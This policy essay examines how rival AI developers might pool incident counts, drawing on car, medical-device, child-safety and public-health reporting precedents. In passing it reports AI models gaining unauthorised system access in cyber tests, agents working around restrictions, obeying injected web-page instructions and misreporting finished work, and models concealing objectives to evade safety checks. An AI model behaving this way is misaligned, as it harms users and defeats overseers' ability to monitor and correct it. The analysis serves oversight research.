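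A developer's incident count can rise because it has searched more of its records, even if its models have not misbehaved again. Anthropic's count rose this way in 2026. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

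Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This makes the count of four more believable than the earlier count of three, though Anthropic still relied on its own model to check its own models. The company came across the missing transcripts while preparing material for an outside reviewer, which suggests that preparing for outside review can itself improve a count.

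Closer inspection has hurt Anthropic's ratings as well. A blog post on the security side of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic therefore retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, whereas a company that never checked its classifier would have kept the better rating.

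### When it pays to conceal an incident

Suppose B has found an incident and cares only about its own costs. It will report if:

cost of reporting < chance of outside discovery × added penalty for concealment

The cost of reporting includes staff time, bad publicity and any regulatory trouble. B would suffer an added penalty if someone else exposed an incident it had hidden. Suppose reporting costs $10,000 and the added penalty is $30,000. If the chance of discovery is 20%, concealment costs B $6,000 on average, which is less than reporting, so B keeps quiet. At 40%, the average rises to $12,000 and B reports. Reporting becomes the less expensive choice when the chance of discovery exceeds one in three.

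Some incidents are much more likely to be discovered than others. If an agent sends a false tip to the police, the police have a copy, but if it reads a file in a customer's account without permission, the only trace may be in the developer's logs. Developers who decided whether to report based on the chance of discovery would report mostly the incidents that outsiders were likely to find anyway, so the pooled count would include too few of the hidden ones.

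User reports raise the chance that a concealed incident will be discovered without the developer's help. The California report recommends letting users report voluntarily while requiring developers to report. Whistleblowers also make discovery more likely, but many existing laws protect only people who report a violation of the law. An engineer who revealed a concealed incident might have no protection if no law had required the company to report it.

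Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) models an enforcement agency that catches only some offenders and offers a lower, certain penalty to anyone who confesses. If that penalty is just below what an offender would face on average by staying silent, offenders confess. They remain about as careful as before, because their expected penalty barely changes, and the agency saves the expense of investigating people who have come forward. For an incident with a 20% chance of discovery, B's cost of reporting should therefore be slightly under 6. B would conceal the incident if that cost were 10, and if it were zero, B would report everything but have less reason to prevent incidents.

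Offenders in this model know what they did, but B doesn't know about the incidents its monitor missed, and it can choose to stay ignorant. Suppose B loses only 5 when an outsider exposes an incident it never noticed, because people forgive a mistake more readily than a cover-up. The better monitor would find 15 more incidents a week, and each has a 20% chance of being discovered by an outsider. If B doesn't install the monitor, its expected loss from these incidents is 15 × 20% × 5, or 15 a week. If B installs it and conceals what it finds, the expected loss is 15 × 20% × 30, or 90. If B installs it and reports the incidents, the loss is 15 × 10, or 150.

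Raising the chance of discovery to 40% makes reporting cheaper than concealment, at 150 against 180, but not looking still costs only 30. A duty to report what a company knows can therefore discourage it from finding out. A developer does benefit from looking, since it can fix faults before they cause a lawsuit or lose it a customer. In the example with a 20% chance of discovery, B would conceal whatever the new monitor found, which would raise its weekly cost from 15 to 90. It would therefore install the monitor only if the benefits of looking, minus the price of the monitor, were worth more than 75 a week. They probably would be for faults that could cost B a great deal, but might not be for small faults that mainly affect other people.

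### Mandates, monitoring standards and planted incidents

A legal duty to report raises the penalty for concealment. If a fine raised B's penalty from 30 to 60, the expected penalty for concealing an incident with a 20% chance of discovery would rise from 6 to 12, and B would report it. But companies don't always comply. The California report cites evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and adds that companies must be able to monitor for an event before they can report it accurately. It also counts it as an advantage that companies bear reporting costs only when an adverse event happens. A developer that does its own monitoring bears those costs only when it finds the event, which gives it a reason to prefer weak monitoring.

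A better mandate would copy CMS and tie money to reporting itself, regardless of how many incidents a developer reports. Each developer would file its incident count and number of sessions every week, even if the count was zero, and would face a financial penalty for filing late. AI has no payer with Medicare's reach, but insurers might fill part of that role by offering better terms to developers that share data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for insurers to build a shared incident database and for governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. Insurers have a strong reason to care about shared faults, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. But their influence has limits. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

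Government purchasing could provide similar pressure, but it depends on politics. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. A company that has lost its federal contracts for reasons unrelated to reporting gains nothing from a purchasing rule that rewards reporting.

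None of this makes a developer look harder for incidents, so a regulator would also need to set a minimum standard for monitoring. The standard might require developers to scan every agent session that has access to outside systems, keep the records for 90 days and have a person review a set share of flagged cases. Small developers would find this expensive, and some customers would object to the extra monitoring of their work. The standard would also go out of date. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

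If the custodian plants incidents, it does not need to prescribe a particular monitor, because it can measure what a monitor catches. Its testers could open ordinary customer accounts at B and give B's agents tasks with a restriction that agents often work around. The testers record the sessions in which this happens. At the end of the week, B files the reference numbers of all the sessions its monitor flagged, and the custodian then checks how many of the testers' sessions are on the list.

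If B flagged 20 of 50 planted incidents, its detection rate is about 40%, and dividing its 15 real reports by 0.4 gives an estimate of 37.5 incidents. If B then raises its detection rate to 80% and reports 30 incidents, dividing by 0.8 gives the same estimate. The correction keeps B from being penalized for looking harder, because its estimated total stays the same and others can see that its detection rate improved.

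Fifty planted incidents give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, which could easily be anywhere from 28% to 54%. The real number of incidents would then be between about 28 and 54 a week. The custodian could narrow the range by combining several weeks of results, as long as the monitor hadn't changed.

More seriously, a developer could train its monitor on the testers' habits, which would make planted incidents even easier to catch than real ones. Alignment tests have a similar problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks companies report. Testers who plant incidents would have to keep changing their accounts and tasks, and even then they couldn't safely stage the most dangerous kinds.

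### What an auditor can see

An auditor could examine the monitoring directly. The best recent evidence on how well this works is METR's review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called its risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

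Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge how the company described its monitoring but could not measure how many incidents the monitoring missed. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its comments but did not change any conclusions.

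METR had wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in a single assessment of the risks from agents they used internally. METR tested internal models, reviewed non-public evidence and wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide what non-public evidence METR published. Competing developers will therefore sometimes open their records to the same outside body, but these four took part by choice, and a company with poor monitoring could have declined.

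Cotra worries that talk of auditing has come too early. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An incident count with a written case definition is much easier to audit, because an auditor can check a claim such as "our monitor flagged 15 sessions that fit this rule" against records, while "the risk is low" requires a judgement about the future.

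Checking what the monitor missed is much harder. With the old monitor, B overlooks 22.5 incidents a week in 30 million sessions, or 0.75 per million. An auditor who read 100,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random would have about a 93% chance of finding no incidents, and would learn almost nothing about B from that result. The auditor would do better to run its own classifier inside B's systems on every session from a risky group, such as those in which an agent met a restriction. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that scanning on this scale is practical. B could keep the text on its own computers and release only the results.

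### Safe harbours and private comparisons

Safe harbours reduce the legal risk of reporting. The California report says reporting systems are likely to work better with them, and cites aviation, where limited immunity from enforcement encourages people to report. GovAI also recommends testing them for AI, and White House officials have urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report. A safe harbour protects a company only from the government that grants it. It can't stop a customer from leaving or a newspaper from printing a ranking, so the reports would also have to be kept confidential.

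The main objection is that a safe harbour may shield negligence. Suppose B knows that its agents keep working around one kind of restriction, reports 30 incidents every week and never repairs the fault. If each report brings immunity, B can let the fault harm its customers indefinitely. A narrower promise would stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but leave them free to investigate the same events by other means. It could also lapse if B failed to fix a known fault within a set time, and it should not take away an injured person's right to sue. But each exception makes B's lawyers more cautious about reporting, so a safe harbour that is strict about negligence will bring in fewer reports.

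A safe harbour alone also doesn't deter deliberate ignorance. The next table shows B's expected weekly costs for the 15 incidents that only the better monitor would find, assuming a 20% chance of discovery. The safe harbour cuts B's cost of reporting an incident from 10 to 5. The monitoring standard raises the penalty for a missed incident from 5 to 30 if B's monitor falls short, so that B gains nothing by claiming it didn't know.

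| What B does | Neither remedy | Safe harbour only | Monitoring standard only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | 15 | 15 | 90 | 90 |
| Looks and conceals | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Looks and reports | 150 | 75 | 150 | 75 |

Looking and reporting is B's cheapest option only when both remedies are in place. It is then cheaper by 15 a week, so the better monitor would have to cost less than that, after subtracting what B saves from any faults it helps fix. The numbers are invented, and with different ones either remedy alone could be enough. But not looking is the cheapest option when neither remedy is in place, and a government that offered immunity without setting a monitoring standard would not make it more expensive.

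In return for reports, the custodian could also send each contributor a private comparison of its own rate with the pooled rate. A company that sent no data would receive neither the comparison nor any alerts, because otherwise it could stay silent and still benefit from its rivals' data. For an incident with a 20% chance of discovery, B loses 10 if it reports and expects to lose 6 if it conceals, so the comparison has to be worth more than 4 per reported incident to change its decision. METR's private reports to four developers are a partial precedent.

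A company could still send invented figures to get its rivals' real ones, which is another reason to plant incidents. The comparison could also mislead an honest company. After B improves its monitor, it reports 1.0 incident per million sessions while the pooled rate is 0.65. A manager who sees only those two numbers may decide that the new monitor is too sensitive. The custodian should therefore show detection rates beside incident rates, so B can see that it catches 80% of planted incidents and the others perhaps 40%.

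Developers' willingness to report also depends on which incidents are counted first. According to the California report, reporting will probably work best for risks that companies and regulators share an interest in reducing, such as agents obeying instructions hidden in a web page. An outsider planted the instruction, the same page may be affecting every developer's agents, and a warning from one company helps the rest. B would still have to explain why its agents obeyed an instruction that better agents would have ignored, but its position would be closer to a hospital's than if it were reporting agents that lied to their users about finished work.

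## What happened when rival companies reported counts in other industries

In the United States, the law requires car makers, medical-device companies, online platforms and driverless-car operators to report problems with their products or services to a body that also receives their rivals' reports. Airlines, by contrast, pool safety data voluntarily. Only the car makers send true aggregate counts. The device makers sent quarterly summaries, and the other two groups send reports of individual events, which officials and journalists add up.

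### Quarterly counts from car makers

Under the TREAD Act of 2000, car makers send early warning data every quarter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. For each model, a company counts the complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealers' reports involving particular parts of the car. It also reports every claim of a death or injury separately, and sends copies of fault reports from people other than dealers, such as its own employees.

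The public sees only some of these data. In 2007 NHTSA ruled that counts of deaths, injuries and property damage would be public, but that counts of complaints, warranty claims and dealers' reports would stay confidential because releasing them could hurt companies competitively. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected tyre makers' argument that the TREAD Act itself made all early warning data secret. Outsiders could therefore see the worst outcomes but not most of the milder signs that might have come first.

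NHTSA could see all the companies' counts, but its own investigative chiefs thought they were of little use, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. A car may have more than 15,000 components, but companies had to sort every problem into 24 codes. A fault in an air bag part inside a seat could go under air bags, seats or the electrical system. When a manufacturer asked which code to use, NHTSA's analysts let it decide.

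Splitting complaints about one fault across several codes can hide the fault, much as narrow categories can hide a general rise in AI incidents. Forty extra complaints would stand out in a code that normally receives 100 a quarter, but ten extra in each of four such codes would look like random variation.

Some miscoding looked deliberate. NHTSA staff told the auditors that certain manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in fault reports to avoid the word "fire", which would have put the report in the fire category. NHTSA had the power to inspect companies' records but had never used it for early warning data, and the head of its defects office said the office relied on the "honor system". Staff could also request the documents behind a count, and did so about 23 times a year between 2006 and 2009, but only about four times a year between 2010 and 2014 because their workload had grown.

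Comparing rivals' reports showed NHTSA officials that one manufacturer was reporting less than similar companies, and two employees telephoned it in late 2011 or early 2012 to ask about inconsistencies. NHTSA took no enforcement action until October 2014, when the manufacturer admitted that it had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. The audit doesn't name the company, but the Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* identifies it as Honda. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to report for more than ten years and blamed internal miscommunication and a software failure. NHTSA discovered the gap in 2004 but did nothing about it until 2014.

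### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "on" position while someone was driving. This shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

NHTSA had been receiving reports of the ignition switch fault since 2003. GM sent the agency an employee's account of a Chevrolet Cobalt that stalled when the driver's knee hit the key holder, and filed the account under "Engine and Engine Cooling". It filed a similar account of another model under "Electrical", and a service bulletin about the problem under "Steering". For one fatal Cobalt crash, GM chose a code meaning that none of the listed parts was involved, although police had blamed the switch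 and the air bags in the report GM attached.

A Wisconsin state trooper wrote that police report in February 2007. The trooper had found five complaints on NHTSA's public website about Cobalt ignition switches turning off on the road, and concluded from them that the same thing had probably stopped the air bags from inflating. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report that year, but neither recorded the connection.

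In March 2007 an NHTSA analyst reported a trend in the early warning data of Cobalt air bags failing to inflate. By September a colleague had proposed an investigation, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. In November a panel turned the proposal down without recording why. Staff later said that the panel had misunderstood when air bags are supposed to inflate. The employee who was meant to keep watching the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

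Complaint rates were also misleading. One investigator opposed the 2007 proposal because the Cobalt drew air bag complaints about as often as similar cars did. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems, and the Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints but second for injury incidents and fourth for fatal ones. A count dominated by minor complaints can look ordinary even when serious cases are unusually common, which is a good reason to count severe AI incidents separately.

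The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran four statistical tests on the counts but did not consistently work out what the results would look like if no car had a defect. NHTSA therefore couldn't tell a real trend from chance. Some of the staff who interpreted the tests had no training in statistics. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software could not read. Staff reviewed only one of 13 later Cobalt reports that may have involved the ignition switch, and they didn't notice the software problem until after the recall.

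NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the audit's recommendations, which included checking how companies assign codes and having outside experts review the statistical tests.

### Device reports outside the public database

Medical device makers normally have to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a separate report on each death, serious injury or malfunction. Doctors and researchers can search these reports in a public database called MAUDE. The FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead if the events were well-known risks of the device. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the agency granted 108 exemptions and companies filed more than six million reports this way between 1997 and June 2019.

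The summaries went into an internal collection that most doctors had never heard of. In 2019, Kaiser Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone there since 2016 instead of being listed individually in MAUDE, the public database. They included malfunctions of surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body. After the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a stapler malfunction, he surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two thirds had experienced one themselves or knew a colleague who had. Each surgeon might have thought such malfunctions were rare, and MAUDE did little to correct that impression.

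The exemption was based on the idea that a known risk needs less attention. But the frequency of a known problem can still change, and detecting that change is the main purpose of surveillance. AI developers could similarly ask to leave out cases where agents work around restrictions, for example, because everybody already knows that agents sometimes do this. That would remove the incidents that developers A to E count.

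The FDA says it began winding down the programme in mid-2017 and required companies that still had exemptions to file quarterly reports in MAUDE. But Kaiser Health News found in the agency's own data that it accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the older channel in the first nine months of 2018. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA maintained that everything since 2017 was available in MAUDE except spreadsheets about breast implants. Both accounts could be accurate, because one public summary may cover many separate events.

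Outsiders had no quick way to check the hidden records. When reporters asked for them, the agency said it would need up to 22 months and saw no "compelling need" to hurry, according to Kaiser Health News. After the stories appeared, it ended the programme and released the old data in June 2019.

The FDA's replacement, voluntary malfunction summary reporting, removed most of the secrecy. Companies can still combine similar malfunctions into a quarterly summary, but the summaries appear in MAUDE with the number of events each one covers, and companies must report deaths and serious injuries individually.

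### A million reports from one company

Federal law requires American online platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house that passes them to the police and publishes yearly figures for each company. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports. More than 2,000 companies had registered to send them, but only about 300 did, and five companies sent over three quarters of the total.

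According to NCMEC, reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, about three quarters of the total. In July 2025, when the half-year total was 485,000, *The New York Times* ran a headline saying that AI-generated images of abuse were flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill later repeated the claim.

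Amazon had sent 380,000 of those 485,000 reports, and by its own account none of them concerned AI-generated material. It had been comparing the data it used to train its models with a database of known abuse images. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single box labelled "Generative AI". One company might tick it for an image made by a model, and another for a user's written request or an old photograph in a training set. The misunderstanding lasted six months, until Bloomberg investigated.

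Many of the reports may not have involved abuse material. Amazon said it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC couldn't sort the real matches from the false ones, because Amazon's reports left out the files, the codes that identify them and where Amazon had found them. Amazon told Engadget that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable.

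Amazon looked far worse than its rivals because it had scanned training data that the law didn't require it to scan. A company that trained a model on the same files without scanning them would have reported nothing. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg investigation, quotes an NCMEC director calling Amazon's volume "really an outlier". The public could easily have concluded from the figures that Amazon's models were unusually likely to produce abuse images, and Pfefferkorn worried that the figures would steer people away from a company that was trying to keep such material out of its models.

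Without Amazon, there were still about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, around six times the total for 2024. Some of that rise is probably real, but more than half of those reports didn't explain how AI was involved, so the form's AI label led the public to overestimate the problem. Companies' own labels on files greatly understated it. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 among the files they received.

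Changes in the law also affected the figures. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, after Congress first required companies to report it. NCMEC thinks the new figure more realistically reflects crimes that were already happening. If a government required AI developers to report a new category of incident, a rise in the first year would likewise be weak evidence that their agents had become more dangerous.

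### Crash reports from driverless cars

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. NHTSA issued an order for these reports rather than relying on the early warning rules. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the early warning data come only once a quarter, do not identify cars with these systems, and cover deaths only after someone alleges a defect. The new reports describe individual crashes. NHTSA publishes them every month, though companies can ask it to withhold three fields, including the written description.

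The reports can't be used to compare companies fairly. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. NHTSA also doesn't collect the number of cars or the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from its data alone. California collects mileage in yearly reports, which companies testing driverless cars there file separately from their collision reports.

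A company can report an event but leave out the worst part, as Cruise did after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report the next day described the collision but did not mention the dragging, and neither did its ten-day report. Cruise first included the dragging in an update on 3 November.

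Cruise's first written report left out the dragging, but NHTSA could have discovered this by comparing the report with a video of the crash. Cruise employees tried to show the agency the video by videoconference on the morning after the crash, but the part with the dragging failed to play. Later that day, before filing the report, Cruise gave NHTSA a copy that did show it, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

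Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Two months later it admitted to submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the false report rather than the crash. A safe harbour for AI developers could similarly protect honest reports of failures while leaving companies liable for false ones.

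As part of the settlement, Cruise had to report its number of cars and miles driven in each ZIP code every 90 days. NHTSA got regular exposure data from Cruise because Cruise had reported badly, but still didn't require the same data from the other companies.

NHTSA loosened the rules for everyone in June 2025. Companies got five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report many driverless-car crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, or driver-assistance crashes where the only serious consequence was a towed car. Consumer Reports criticised the change on towing and said the Department of Transportation should be strengthening the programme instead. Comparisons of crash counts from before and after June 2025 need to account for the new rules.

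NHTSA also dropped the requirement to file a report in months with no crashes. This saves paperwork, but it makes missing reports harder to spot. Developer E averages 2.5 incidents a week, so it would have about four weeks a year with no incidents by chance alone. If Developer E filed nothing in those weeks, the custodian couldn't tell whether there had been no incidents, the monitor had broken, or someone had forgotten to file the report.

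In May 2026 the regulator decided to keep the order in its 2025 form, and plans to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects requests to collect total mileage, near misses and independently verified reports, mainly because of the extra burden. It describes the order as a way to find crashes worth investigating, not as a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and notes that the agency can ask for mileage once an investigation begins. That approach is reasonable for finding defects but poorly suited to surveillance, because analysts need exposure data before they can tell whether anything is worth investigating.

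| | Cars | Medical devices | Online platforms | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers | Manufacturers with an exemption | Platforms, cloud and AI companies | 106 named manufacturers and operators |
| What they report | Counts of complaints and claims by model and part, plus death and injury reports | Summaries of well-known problems | Suspected child sexual abuse | Crashes above a set severity |
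| How often | Quarterly | Quarterly | When a company becomes aware | Within five days, or monthly for minor crashes |
| Who sees it | NHTSA; the public sees some counts | The FDA, until 2019 | NCMEC and police; the public sees totals | NHTSA; the public sees most fields |
| What it caught | A trend of air bag failures in 2007 | No clear public example | More than 53,000 urgent cases in 2025 | Crashes that led to numerous investigations |
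| What went wrong | NHTSA missed the ignition switch, and companies omitted or miscoded reports | Surgeons could not see stapler malfunctions | The public mistook Amazon's scans for AI-generated images | Cruise left out the dragging, and companies detect crashes unequally |

### Which failures came from counting itself

If aggregating reports caused a failure, giving the receiving body a full description of every event should prevent it. Aggregation doesn't explain most of the ignition-switch failure, because NHTSA had the trooper's report, employees' accounts and an early warning about the air bags. Its staff didn't connect them, and its managers declined to investigate. Vague codes made the pattern harder to see in the counts, but better codes would not have corrected the panel's misunderstanding of air bags.

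In the medical-device case, secrecy was probably a larger problem than aggregation. Surgeons could have found the stapler malfunctions if companies had filed each one in MAUDE, but they could also have found a published quarterly total for each type of stapler. The companies had permission to report this way, and the FDA decided who could see the results.

Amazon sent individual reports, but each contained so little information that NCMEC could do hardly anything except count them. The huge rise in reports came from unequal detection, because Amazon had begun searching its training data on a scale its rivals did not match. A paragraph from Amazon explaining what it was scanning would have prevented the misunderstanding, but the difference in detection would have remained.

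Cruise left the dragging out of a detailed form, and an aggregate count would have recorded one crash whether or not Cruise mentioned it, so the omission had nothing to do with aggregation. The missing 1,700 claims and the "strange odor" reports also look like failures of honesty, though some of these cases are less certain. The recreational-vehicle maker blamed a software fault, which could be true, and a regulator who sees only a low count cannot tell.

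### What AI developers would inherit

Unequal detection would almost certainly affect AI incident counts too, and the problem would probably be worse. A serious car crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report, even if the manufacturer's data are poor, whereas some AI incidents leave a trace only in the developer's logs. Amazon's case also shows that one AI company can dominate a national total by choosing to search harder.

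Concealment would be harder to expose for the same reason. NHTSA could check Cruise's account against a video. The closest equivalent for AI is the record of the agent's session, which the developer controls, so a custodian would need developers to keep those records and hand some of them over on request. Comparing rivals would also help. At the usual rate of 0.5 incidents per million sessions, developer B should report about 15 incidents a week. If it reported five or fewer, the custodian should ask why, since chance would produce a count that low in only about 0.3% of weeks. B might have improved its agents, but NHTSA's experience suggests that the custodian should ask at once instead of waiting years for a developer to confess.

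Developers are likely to miscode incidents if each interprets the categories alone. A company that wanted to avoid recording a workaround could call it "unexpected tool use", much as car makers avoided the word "fire". NHTSA staff believed they would need new regulations before they could give manufacturers more guidance. A custodian for AI incidents should have authority from the start to rule on borderline cases and make every developer follow the ruling.

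Weak analysis is the easiest failure to avoid, at least at first. NHTSA had four people handling early warning data for the whole car industry and one person screening about 330 consumer complaints a day. Fifty AI incidents a week would be manageable for a small team with one trained statistician, provided that someone had the authority to open investigations and kept track of any that were postponed.

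The custodian could also avoid most of the harm from aggregation by collecting a short description of each rare incident. NHTSA estimates that a company needs about two hours to complete a crash report. At that rate, reporting the 2,600 workarounds that developers A to E record in a year would take 5,200 hours, or two or three full-time employees across all five companies. Full root-cause analyses would take far longer. Even short reports would be impractical for common events, such as agents overstating what they have finished, because there could be more than a million cases a week. Developers would have to send counts of those events and a random sample of cases for the custodian to read.

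## Who holds the data and who can demand it

Developers A to E could send their weekly counts to a regulator, a security agency, an industry body or a research centre, or they could keep their records and let an outside body query them. The recipient will probably promise to use the data only for safety, but courts and enforcement agencies can sometimes obtain data despite such a promise. American health departments and airlines have spent decades negotiating who may see the data they share.

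### How health departments took control of their data

When BioSense expanded to civilian hospitals, CDC asked many of them directly for data. On a web page from those years, *For Hospitals*, CDC assured them that no names, Social Security numbers or medical record numbers would leave the hospital. Each hospital gave every record a code and kept the list matching codes to patients, in case a health department needed to follow up.

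This protected patients but left out the state and local health departments, which are legally responsible for public health in their areas. *Views on increased federal access to state and local National Syndromic Surveillance* (Schmit, Willis and colleagues, 2023) reports that local officials resented being bypassed and that federal staff sometimes misinterpreted the early data. CDC's redesign, BioSense 2.0, therefore gave the departments control. An association of state health officials used a contractor to store the data on servers that CDC did not control.

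Under the Vermont Department of Health's *BioSense 2.0 Information Sharing and Data Use Agreement* (2013), the department had a secure space where only it could see patient-level records, and a shared space where it decided which totals to show to other states, CDC or the public. CDC would receive at least a city, county or state total. Hospitals still owned the data they sent and could leave with 30 days' notice. But they had no right to get back data from outside the secure space, and the agreement warned them that public-records laws might apply.

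BioSense 2.0 restricted CDC's access so tightly that CDC could not help health departments find errors in their data. Its successor, today's national programme, moved the data back to CDC's servers in 2014 and relied on contracts to preserve local control. Each department has a site administrator who approves users and sets sharing rules, according to CDC's *Getting Started as a Site Administrator* (2023). A few federal staff can see all the data to maintain the system, but for public-health work CDC by default sees only totals for federal regions, each covering several states.

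*Data Sharing in a Decentralized Public Health System*, a 2024 viewpoint by Rigby and Ferdinand, illustrates the drawback of pooled data with the region that contains Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington. If visits rise there, CDC cannot tell whether Washington has an outbreak, Washington and Alaska have two unrelated ones, or a single outbreak has spread from Washington to Oregon. To find out, it has to ask the states for permission. A custodian that received only a pooled total from developers A to E would have the same difficulty. A rise from 50 incidents to 55 could mean that incidents tripled at E or rose by 10% at every developer.

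### The Distribute project

While CDC was building BioSense, ten health departments in the United States and Canada took part in a much simpler project called Distribute, which a professional society for disease surveillance began in 2006. *Applying a New Model for Sharing Population Health Data to National Syndromic* (Olson, Paladini and colleagues, 2011) describes how each department kept its patient records and sent the society a small table of the day's emergency visits, in total and for influenza-like illness, by age group and area.

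Each department used its own case definition. Outside the influenza season, the syndrome made up 1.4% of visits in some places and more than 6% in others, so nobody could compare levels across departments. But over two winters, the trend in the combined figures closely matched that of CDC's established network of reporting doctors, with a correlation of 0.96, and the figures usually arrived at least a week earlier. When two departments tried each other's definitions, each department's own definition seemed to match local laboratory results better. Still, many departments made their definitions more alike as they studied their neighbours' curves.

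Running the Distribute network cost less than $200,000 a year, while BioSense cost about $30 million. The comparison makes Distribute look cheaper than it was, because the departments had already built their own systems with other money. The low cost and local control attracted participants. CDC helped expand the project nationwide during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and by early 2011 it had more than 40 reporting sites and covered over 40% of the country's emergency visits.

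Distribute is the closest health precedent for what the five developers would do. It suggests that they could start before agreeing on every detail of a definition, as long as analysts followed each developer's trend rather than ranking the developers. Customers and journalists would be tempted to rank them anyway, though few people rank health departments. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that totals limit deeper analysis. The custodian that traced 18 incidents to one software package could not have done so without line lists.

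### What happened to the agreements in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some states gave federal officials wider access to their syndromic data and others did not. The White House task force then requested and received the COVID-19 data from CDC. This emergency action did not follow the agreements, and some state and local epidemiologists felt that the government had discarded those agreements.

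In September 2021 Schmit and colleagues asked state and local officials what worried them about giving CDC more access. Fifteen of them rated the concerns from 1 to 5. They worried most that federal staff would share data or act on it without telling the state, which scored 4.60. Misinterpretation scored 4.53. For example, an analyst in another city might mistake the extra visits during a local festival for an outbreak. Public-records requests scored 4.40. The most popular remedy was to involve state and local staff in the analysis, which 14 of the 15 called very important.

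The existing agreements at least partly covered all but three of the remedies the officials proposed. The officials may not have known this, or they may no longer have believed that written terms would protect them. The sample was small and deliberately excluded federal officials, so it provides little evidence of how CDC saw the dispute.

Rigby and Ferdinand argue that the agreements hamstrung the federal response. That is plausible, though they don't estimate what earlier access would have changed. They propose a governing group of state and local officials with the authority to open the data in an emergency and close them afterwards. They also want records of who looked at the data, a way to remove users who break the rules, and strict limits on uses outside public health. CDC has since begun replacing its many separate agreements with a single "core" agreement, which has common terms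 for all data and an addendum for each type.

An agreement between AI developers and a custodian should likewise specify in advance who can declare an emergency, which records the declaration opens, how soon the developers must be told and when access ends. Otherwise, the first serious AI incident could lead to the same kind of improvised override, and developers might send less data afterwards.

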